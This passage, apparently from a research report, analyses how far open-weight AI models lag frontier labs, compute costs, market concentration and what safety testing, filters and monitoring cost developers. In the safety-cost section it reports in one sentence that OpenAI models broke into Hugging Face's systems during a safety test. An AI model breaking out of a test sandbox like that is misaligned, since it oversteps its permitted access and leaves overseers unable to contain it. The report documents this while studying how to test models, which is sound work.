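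| Barry | Hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The figures show no steady trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag grew by a month, and the gap in points rose from about 7 to 8, a change within the margin of error. UK AISI found a smaller lag in hacking than the 6–10 months it had measured for earlier open models.

A follower on a fixed budget should have fallen about a year and a half further behind over three years. The measured lag hardly moved, so these companies were clearly not in that position. Bigger final training runs do not fully explain how they kept up. According to Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2 took only about a quarter more training compute than V3 had a year earlier, yet it scored 146 on the index, up from V3's 133. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, though the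 estimate for GPT-5's compute is speculative and the ratio could be quite wrong. Better methods must account for much of these results, and distillation may account for some.

### Why estimates for the same model differ

At least four assessments of GLM-5.2 reached different conclusions about how far it lags the leaders. Z.ai placed its coding ability between two Claude models, the older of which was two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a public index to estimate an overall lag of 3.4 months. CAISI's general comparison put the lag at six months. UK AISI found that the model matched a four-month-old Claude model on short hacking tasks but only a seven-month-old one on longer attacks.

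Public tests make trailing developers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can train for these tests, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on the public tests and 8–10 months on the private ones. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro similarly implied a lag of two months, compared with CAISI's figure of eight.

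Tests with a ceiling do the same. CAISI reported these percentage scores for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to public software) | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language, not public) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
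| ExploitBench (turning a known flaw into an attack) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

Mythos Preview scored about twice as high as Z.ai's model or more in the last two rows, which involve long tasks where neither model is near the maximum. The first two rows alone would suggest that Z.ai had caught up. We would expect this pattern if Fogelson and colleagues are right, although PortBench also differs in being private.

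Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July set off a similar public argument. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead after it beat the newest Claude and GPT models in a website-coding ranking. In the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that the model had overturned the belief in a lag of six to eight months behind the U.S.

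Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI, however, found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the latest leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives its ExploitBench score as 32%, against an average of 76% for the top American models. It did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did in 20. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated the overall lag at four months or more, with six as his best guess. Kimi K3 may well have caught up in website coding, but the claim that China had caught up in general was too strong.

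### Unreleased models and faster progress

All of these lags are measured from public release dates. Leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Epoch AI leaves out any model without enough public results. If a leader had a model for three months before releasing it, a measured lag of four months would actually be seven. Followers have unreleased models too, which offsets part of this, but a company trying to win customers from the leaders has less reason to wait. The public figures are therefore probably too low, but outsiders can't tell by how much because they don't know how long either side holds its models back.

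A lag in months also doesn't show how much the leader improves in that time. In yaroslavvb's comparison, GLM-5.2 scored 51, 3.4 months after the first closed model reached that score. The best closed model had already reached 60. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a model with a six-month lead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as its follower can. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the leader can handle tasks more than three times as long. The difference in what the models can do can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

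### Models on home computers

A person who only wants to run a model needs no training budget. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its work on the subject, reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. Gundlach and colleagues explain why running a model gets easier so fast. They assume that the size of model a user can afford, adjusted for better methods, grows ninefold a year. Trained in the usual way, a model nine times as large takes about 81 times the compute, so the user benefits from a much larger training run that someone else paid for.

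Home users still depend on a company to train and publish the model. If well-funded followers stopped releasing their weights, home users would lose most of this progress, no matter how cheap chips became.

Some dangerous abilities pose a risk even in models that lag behind the leaders. Fogelson and colleagues note that much of the harm may become possible once a model passes a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps towards a biological weapon. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the leaders at hacking. Pilz and colleagues hope that leaders will use their stronger models to find and repair such flaws first, but in this case the repair already existed and users were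 still exposed until the update reached them.

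## What cheaper computing does to market concentration

Cheaper compute has let more companies sell models that can do what the leading models could do a few months earlier, but staying among the leaders is still expensive. The leaders put their savings into more compute, and they spread the cost of each new model over far more customers than a small company has. Further up the supply chain, a handful of companies provide most of the chips, memory and data centres.

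### Why scale pays

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a model into three parts: a large one-time cost for pretraining, a smaller cost for adapting the model to each new field, and a low cost for running each request. Because one model can correct prose, write code and plan a holiday, the developer can spread the pretraining cost over many kinds of customer.

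cost per user = fixed cost ÷ number of users + cost of serving one user

Suppose two companies each spend $500 million a year developing equally good models, and each user costs $60 a year to serve. If one company has 50 million users and the other has one million, the larger spends $70 per user and the smaller spends $560. If all of this money goes on compute and the price of compute halves, the figures fall to $35 and $280, so the smaller company's cost per user is still eight times as high.

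A small company does much better if it stops trying to match the leader. If it can reproduce last year's model for $20 million, its cost is $50 per user. But if the leader spends its savings on a better model, the small company can't match it without its cost rising above $500 per user again.

Serving users is expensive. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue that quarter was $11.6 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That left about $5.1 billion for research and everything else. A company with a hundredth of the revenue and the same margin would have had $51 million, roughly what one model like DeepSeek-V3 probably cost in full.

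Size also helps a developer buy compute on better terms. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its compute bill, and told investors that this cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. The short-term compute and $2 billion of charges for a donation programme turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Start-ups can't sign commitments as large as Anthropic's, which now total about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, including $121 billion to Google's cloud.

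### How fast the leaders' spending grows

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Because a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, the cost of a training run should grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49), close to Epoch AI's own figure of 3.5-fold. Leading developers have used cheaper chips to train bigger models and have also raised their budgets.

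The cost of the most expensive known training run has grown more slowly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database and finds that this cost rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about a doubling each year, to hundreds of millions of dollars. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Outsiders have to estimate the size of most of these runs, so the true growth rate could be anywhere from a factor of 2 to a factor of 3.5 a year.

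Total spending on compute is easier to observe. Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier.

The large technology companies that build most of the data centres have also raised their plans during the year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects their forecasts for capital spending in 2026:

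| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon's combined capital spending was $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). Fitzgerald thinks it will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027.

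These totals overstate the growth in frontier AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. The cloud companies also rent many of their chips to other businesses, including smaller developers. Higher prices explain part of the increase as well. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned spending to more expensive memory chips.

### Whether cheaper compute raises spending on it

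When a new method halves the compute a task needs, companies could spend less on compute. They could also find so many new uses for it that they spend more, which economists call a strong rebound effect. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch between compute and other things, such as human labour, when their relative prices change. In a standard model,

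compute spending ÷ other spending = k × p^(1 − σ)

where *p* is the price of compute relative to other goods and *k* is a constant. Suppose a company with a fixed budget of $100 million spends $10 million of it on compute, and then the price of compute falls to a quarter:

| σ | New spending on compute | Amount of compute, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.3 million | 2.1 times |
| 1 | $10 million | 4 times |
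| 2 | $30.8 million | 12.3 times |

The company uses more compute in every case, but it spends more on compute only if σ is above 1.

After the success of DeepSeek-R1, many commentators predicted lower demand for chips. Epoch AI disagreed, arguing that σ is above 1 for AI. Others had already disagreed by citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. Epoch AI considers that argument weak because efficiency doesn't always increase use. More efficient use of water has often increased consumption, but most studies of modern energy use find that efficiency reduces it, and better fuel economy in cars mostly just saves money.

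The evidence from the history of computing is mixed. The price of a calculation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US economic output in 2000, so σ seems to have been above 1 during that period. The share then declined, perhaps because someone who already owns a good phone has little use for a second.

Epoch AI expects that demand for AI won't saturate in this way if AI learns to do most of the work people do. Wages make up about 60% of American output and computing hardware about 0.6%, so spending on compute could grow a hundredfold before it matched the wage bill. If progress instead stopped at chatbots, nearly everyone would soon have one, and further falls in the price of compute would reduce total spending on it.

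As evidence, Epoch AI notes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods improved. That increase doesn't isolate the effect of price, because investors also came to expect much more from AI. When chip rental prices rose in the winter of 2025–26, the leaders' spending kept climbing, so demand was growing for reasons other than falling prices. Still, an elasticity above 1 is the better guess for the next few years. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), and companies have only begun to hand work over to agents.

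If that guess is right, falling compute costs raise the budget a company needs to lead. Saturation would help followers, because leaders would have less reason to keep increasing their spending.

### Competition among the most capable models

In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition. Sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4, and the leaders' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. But Korinek and Vipra warned that rising development costs reduce the number of companies a market of a given size can support. A simple version of their argument is

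maximum number of companies = revenue left after serving costs ÷ cost of staying at the frontier

If AI companies together have $40 billion a year left after the cost of serving customers, and staying at the frontier costs each company $8 billion a year, there is room for five companies. If the amount left triples to $120 billion and the cost of staying at the frontier quadruples to $32 billion, there is room for only three.

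Korinek and Vipra did not know whether revenue or compute costs would grow faster. At Anthropic, revenue has grown faster. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, while its compute costs for the first nine months rose a little over fourfold. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 look worse, with $13 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Investors covered the difference. As long as they are willing to, more companies can stay at the frontier than customers alone would support.

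Online platforms went through a similar period in the 2000s, when many companies lost money for years until one or a few survived and began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra expect some of the same forces in AI. Habit keeps users from switching, and a company can train its next model partly on data from its users. They also describe a feedback loop in which better internal models speed up a developer's research, which leads to still better models. METR's evidence that AI assistance has sped up Anthropic's research makes this loop more plausible than it was in 2024. Network effects are much weaker than on a social network, though, because a ChatGPT user gains little when others join.

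New companies with enough money can still enter the market. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the top three models within 17 months of its founding. But in 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Buying chips is a fast way to build a strong model, but it does not guarantee enough customer demand to use them all.

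Companies with less money have mostly stopped competing to build frontier models. In 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of training was an important reason.

At the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, received another 30%. Google received 7%, and Anthropic was too small to list separately. By March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the market, according to S&P Global (2026). A leading company can evidently lose market share quickly, but so far it has lost that share to another company with billions of dollars to spend.

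### Prices for abilities that are a few months old

Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so sellers compete mainly on the cost of running it. Suppose a cloud company runs a model on 16 chips at $2 an hour each, and together they produce 20,000 tokens a second. That is 72 million tokens an hour for $32, or 44 cents per million. If the company charges $2 per million, a rival with the same costs can charge $1 and still make a profit. A seller with a quarter as many requests on the same number of chips pays $1.78 per million, so scale matters here too, but none of these sellers has to recover the cost of training.

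A developer that publishes its model's weights has to recover research costs that other companies hosting the model don't have. If it spends $200 million a year on research compute and sells 100 trillion tokens in that year, it must charge $2 per million tokens on top of the cost of running the model, and the other hosts can undercut it. Publishing weights makes more sense for a company that earns its money elsewhere, as Meta does from advertising. Meta was also late to language models, and Korinek and Vipra argue that giving Llama away was the only way it could become a relevant competitor.

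In November 2024, OpenAI charged about $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, then its best general model. In late 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.96 at peak times and matched GPT-5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o, in CAISI's tests. The price per answer may not have fallen, because reasoning models write much longer answers. A 1,000-token answer from GPT-4o cost about one cent, while a 5,000-token answer from V4 Pro costs about two cents but is usually better.

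Efficient open-weight models also need much less hardware than leading ones. Memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models, according to a report by Jason Li listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, the closed model's owner can no longer charge much extra for it. With a lag of four to eight months, a leader has little time to earn back what it spent on training. A company that spent $400 million on a training run and expects a free equivalent in six months needs about $67 million a month above its serving costs to break even. Anthropic had about $1.7 billion a month in the second quarter of 2026, and a company a hundredth of its size would have had $17 million. Cheap open-weight models may therefore hurt mid-sized companies with closed models more than they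 hurt the leaders.

The leaders still appear to have many more business customers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, and found 311 supply relationships involving OpenAI, 236 involving Anthropic and 67 involving DeepSeek. These counts don't measure usage, since one customer may use a model a thousand times as much as another. The documents were mostly in English, so the search probably missed many of DeepSeek's customers. Companies that download DeepSeek's weights also often have no relationship with DeepSeek.

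### Chips, memory and cloud companies

Cen and colleagues also measured concentration in different parts of the industry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They calculate each company's share of all relationships, square the shares and add them up. If *n* companies have equal shares, the index is 1/*n*, so dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated:

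| Part of the industry | Companies | Share of relationships held by the top tenth | Equivalent number of equal-sized companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other compute | 740 | 86% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |

Compute is the most concentrated part. The real concentration is probably higher than the index shows, because the index counts a small contract the same as a huge one. The measured concentration also depends on the starting point of the search, because Cen and colleagues began with 36 model developers.

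They conclude that concentration is rising, because the top tenth of companies holds a growing share of relationships. But they also report a rise in the equivalent number of equal-sized companies, which suggests that concentration is falling. As the network grows, the top tenth includes more companies, so its share can rise even if no single company becomes more dominant.

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs in early 2024. That estimate excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI's sales data include those chips, and two Nvidia chips still accounted for 79% of spending in late 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, is further upstream. Cen and colleagues found that it was the closest to the start of the supply chain among the organisations with the most supply relationships.

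Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, take most of the profit from the shortage in AI memory. Samsung's margin reached a record 72%, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*, and the company expects the shortage to get worse in 2027. Suppliers with so few rivals can take part of what developers save through better training methods. If a method doubles what a developer can do with each chip, the developer will be willing to pay more for the chip, and in a shortage it may have to.

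Developers depend on cloud companies for money as well as chips. Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's compute, agreed to invest up to $4 billion in the company in 2023 and committed another $25 billion in April 2026, InterCapital reports. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, one of the largest users of its chips, but by February 2026 news reports put the likely deal at about $20 billion.

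Deals that give a cloud company a share of an AI developer's profits can lower costs. The cloud company has less reason to add a large margin of its own, and it can build data centres to suit the developer. Korinek and Vipra worry more about the power these deals give the cloud company, which could favour its own models or deny rivals the chips they need. In 2024 they warned that Microsoft, as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could cripple OpenAI.

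That danger has shrunk for the largest developers. OpenAI now also rents from Amazon and Google, and Anthropic uses Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX. A smaller developer has less choice, particularly if a cloud company invested in it partly with computing credits that can be spent only on that company's cloud.

### The leaders' share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five leading developers together probably used less than half. The rest of the compute ran video and advertisement recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, and AI for images, biology and robots. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips, but its DeepMind laboratory probably used less than half of those chips.

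Epoch AI expects the leaders' share to grow. OpenAI's compute has roughly quadrupled each year, and Anthropic's has probably grown faster, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If two companies start with 20% and keep quadrupling while the total triples,

share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

Their share reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. This is only an illustration, and the two can't grow faster than the total forever.

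After two and a half years, the world would have nearly 16 times as much compute as at the start, and everyone outside the two companies would have 11 to 12 times as much. A university group could run much larger experiments than today, even as its share of the total shrank.

A shortage of cash may eventually slow the leaders. Fitzgerald reports that the free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. But Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the first obstacle to more compute.

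### What competition authorities have found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned in June 2023 that a few companies might control the data, talent and computing power that AI requires. In January 2024 it asked for information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The US Department of Justice examined Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up that helps customers get more work out of their GPUs. Korinek and Vipra report that the department's concerns included how Nvidia decides who gets chips.

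In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) identified three risks to competition in AI. Companies that control important inputs might restrict access, established companies might use existing products to distort competition, and partnerships might extend the power of dominant companies. That July, the CMA, the two American antitrust agencies and the European Union's competition commissioner raised similar concerns in a rare joint statement. Neither was a ruling that a company had broken the law.

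In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) formally found that Google has a "substantial and entrenched" position in search, including the AI answers shown in its search results. The CMA can now consider stricter rules for the company. Google can put a new model in front of everyone who already uses its search engine, an advantage a smaller developer would lack even if its compute were free.

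## What safety work costs and how the burden depends on size

Running a major evaluation on one AI model costs from a few dollars to about $10,000, and filtering a model's training data can take less than 1% of the compute used for training. Almost any developer can therefore afford some safety work. A full programme is much harder for a small company to afford because it requires specialists, secure systems and repeated tests. The cost of these does not shrink in proportion to a company's budget, and cheaper compute reduces only part of it.

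### Fixed costs and costs that grow

Some costs are much the same for every developer. A company needs a written risk policy, a secure place to keep its weights and a set of tests, whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. It has to test each new model, and it may pay for red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. The cost of filters and monitoring grows with use. Interpretability research, which examines the calculations inside a model, costs more for a larger model, and so does any experiment that involves training one. Over a year:

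safety cost = fixed cost + (models released × cost per model) + (requests × cost per request)

Much of the fixed cost is salaries. Ten specialists at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, excluding compute. Test material is also expensive. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that WMDP, a collection of documents and test questions related to hazardous knowledge, cost over $200,000 to make. Its makers shared it with other researchers, so later developers can test their models on it without paying to recreate it.

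Testers also have to contain the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A small developer that tests a strong model's hacking skills needs a sandbox as secure as a large developer's.

Even leading developers have to ration their resources. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI) by four and a half months to free resources for another goal that it expected to bring greater safety benefits.

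### The price of testing a model

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the prices of well-known tests, most of which have an AI agent work through long tasks:

| Test | Task | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Questions that require web searches and other tools | $8–2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Seven problems in AI research engineering | $140–840 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
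| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers from scratch | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks | about $40,000 |

These are mainly tests of ability. Tests for hacking or deception also have agents do long tasks, so the computing should cost roughly as much, but specialists often have to design the tasks and judge the results.

One run of each task is rarely enough. On a customer-service benchmark, agents succeeded 60% of the time on a single run, but only 25% of the time when they had to succeed in eight out of eight runs. Running the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model.

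Safety tests can require many more runs because the failures that matter may be rare. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once needs about

n ≈ 3 ÷ p runs

For a failure that happens once in a thousand runs, that is 3,000 runs. At the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run, this would cost about $5,500 for one scenario and $110,000 for 20. The number of runs depends on how rare the failure is, not on the size of the company. But a leading developer whose agents take billions of actions has reason to look for rarer failures than a start-up with few customers does.

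Testers can save money on simple question-and-answer benchmarks by using a hundredth of the questions, which often ranks models in nearly the same order as the full set. For agent benchmarks, the best methods reduce the cost only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The cost also depends on how testers set up the agent. On one set of web tasks, one agent scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171.

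The latest models make thorough tests more expensive. UK AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that recent models can productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens on hacking tasks as standard tests had allowed. Before November 2025, extra tokens had rarely changed the results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that a higher limit also changes how fast the leading models appear to improve. A test that costs $10,000 under the old limit could cost $100,000–500,000 under the new one. A developer that keeps the old limit saves money, but its results may make the model look safer than it is.

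Outside testers face limits that money alone cannot remove. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap.

### Filters and monitoring

The percentage by which a filter slows a model depends on how large the filter is compared with the model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) measured a set of safeguards on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The model took 310 milliseconds to respond, and the safeguards added 88 milliseconds, or 28.4%. Nearly half of the added time came from a filter for statistically odd text, which some automated attacks produce. If the same safeguards worked for a model that took ten times as long to respond, they would add only 2.8%. A developer with a small model may therefore face a larger percentage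 slowdown for the same protection.

Some defences cost much more than others. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared several and found that running costs rise with the number of tokens a defence adds, especially tokens the model has to write. SmoothLLM, which sends the model several altered copies of each request, added the most output.

Better design can greatly reduce the compute that a safety filter needs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter for Anthropic's Claude models that was harder to defeat than the previous system but used 50% more compute. The researchers then added a classifier that needs less compute to check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. This and other engineering improvements cut the new filter's compute by a factor of 5.4, to about 28% of what the previous system used (1.5 ÷ 5.4). Any developer can copy the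 published design but would still have to train the classifiers.

For a company with few customers, filters are a small expense. If safeguards had added 28.4% to the $9 million that Z.ai spent on inference in the first half of 2025, they would have cost $2.6 million, or 1.4% of what the company spent on R&D compute in the same period. The 28.4% measures added time, so treating it as added cost is only roughly right. A leading company with a billion users pays far more in total, and OpenAI's new safety monitoring alone adds about 20% to compute. The running cost of filters therefore does little to explain why a second-tier company doesn't use them, though the company may still be unwilling to pay it.

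### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that safety research used 6% of its R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety's share of AI-led research was about 12%, according to IT之家. That share may be higher partly because safety researchers do fewer large training runs, which would fit Anthropic's caution that their work usually needs less compute.

Even 6% is a lot of computing at Anthropic's size. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If half of that went to R&D, roughly OpenAI's proportion in 2025, 6% of the R&D half would be about $300 million. Z.ai spent $216 million on all its R&D compute over a full year.

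The percentage depends heavily on what counts as safety, and Anthropic calls its estimate conservative because of what it excludes. Suppose 6% of a company's R&D compute goes to pure safety work and another 10% to work that improves both safety and capabilities. The company could report anything from 6% to 16%. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because they aim to slow AI progress and a loose definition would let companies get around limits on capabilities work. That rule suits their purpose, but it would understate a company's safety effort.

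Leaving out safety classifiers can also make a large difference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of what a company might disclose, with 4% of all compute going to classifiers that check for misuse, 4% to R&D with minimal effects on capabilities, and 64% to capabilities R&D. The non-capabilities share of R&D is also about 6% here, but adding the classifiers would double the total from 4% to 8% of all compute.

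Compute is convenient to measure, and Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. But the share of compute used for safety doesn't show how many people work on safety or how good their work is. A company could raise that share by running wasteful experiments.

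One week of data from one company is also not a standard for judging others. Anthropic described its measures as prototypes and said that comparisons between laboratories would need common methods and independent checks. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI R&D, safety R&D and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Such reports from MiniMax or Z.ai would allow a direct comparison with the leaders, provided that all the companies defined safety work the same way.

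### The same programme in different budgets

Suppose a full safety programme costs $10 million a year, and filters and monitoring cost another 5% of whatever the developer spends:

| Annual budget | Programme alone | Programme with filters and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 55% |
| $100 million | 10% | 15% |
| $216 million | 4.6% | 9.6% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The $20 million row matches what Arcee says it spent on four models, and the $216 million row matches Z.ai's R&D compute.

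The programme's fixed costs take up 50 times as large a share of a $100 million budget as of a $5 billion one. When costs that grow with the budget are included, the smaller company's share is only about three times as large. The burden is therefore most unequal for work that every developer has to do once, such as building tests and securing weights.

A rule requiring every developer to spend the same percentage on safety would produce unequal programmes. At 6%, the $5 billion developer would have $300 million for safety. The $100 million developer would have $6 million, which is too little for the $10 million programme.

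The example overstates the burden on some small developers, because they don't all need the same safety programme. A leading developer is usually the first to build a model with a new dangerous ability, so it has to invent the tests for it. A developer that reaches the same ability six months later can often use published tests. A start-up that makes a model for sorting invoices doesn't need a team of virologists. But a second-tier company whose model is nearly as good at hacking as the leaders' best has to do most of the same safety work as the leaders, on a far smaller budget.

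### Whether cheaper compute makes safety work cheaper

Cheaper compute lowers the cost of experiments and tests but not of salaries. Suppose $7 million of the $10 million programme pays for people and $3 million for compute, and the developer also spends $20 million on a training run. If the price of a FLOP then falls to a quarter, the training run costs $5 million and the safety programme $7.75 million. The programme's cost has gone from half that of the training run to about one and a half times as much.

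Safety work has become cheaper in this example, but its cost has risen relative to the cost of training the model. Developers who can enter the field only because training costs $5 million will find the safety programme harder to afford than the training. Better training methods also raise the relative cost of safety work, because they make training cheaper but not experts' time.

The example also assumes that compute prices fall. For teams that rented H100s in the winter of 2025–26, the 38% rise in contract rents would have raised the cost of safety experiments from $3 million to $4.1 million.

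Testing costs are rising in some respects and falling in others. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, published by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely tests of new abilities may cost millions of dollars a year, because models do better when testers spend more on running them. But if the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, as *The Price of Progress* found, a test that costs a leading developer $100,000 would cost a follower $32,000–45,000 six months later, as long as the follower doesn't also need higher token limits.

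AI assistance could reduce the labour cost of safety work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes progress on CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark 15 months later. A small safety team could now leave much of this checking to an agent. But rerunning existing code is easier than original research, and easier than PaperBench, where the model has to write the code itself.

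With more help, researchers also have more experiments to run. If Tadepalli's formula for AI research holds for safety research, a team that doubles its labour with AI assistants but keeps the same chips would work about 46% faster (2^0.55 = 1.46). To work twice as fast, it would also need twice the compute. Leading developers have more chips, and they can use their strongest models before anyone else.

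### Open-weight models and university research

Open-weight models save safety researchers their largest expense, training a model to study, and let them examine the model's internals. A company that sells access to a closed model usually shows outsiders only the model's answers. If the company changes or withdraws the model, outsiders can no longer repeat their experiments on it.

*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, describes how researchers in David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University run experiments. Each researcher has about one graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory for trying out ideas. For larger experiments, they share a few servers with eight A100 chips each. Those who study very large models start with commercial ones such as GPT-4 and then try to reproduce the results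 on open models.

Memory determines which models a group like this can study. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and fits easily on one of the cards. One with 70 billion takes up 140 gigabytes and needs a shared server. DeepSeek-V3 does not fit on one of these servers even at 8 bits. The group could link two servers or compress the weights further, but compression changes the model slightly, which is a drawback when studying exactly how it works.

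Most academics may have less than that. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a survey of academic AI researchers in April 2024, found that a typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. One professor's college had no cluster, only a desktop with four consumer graphics cards. The survey is more than two years old, and it spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so it may not be representative.

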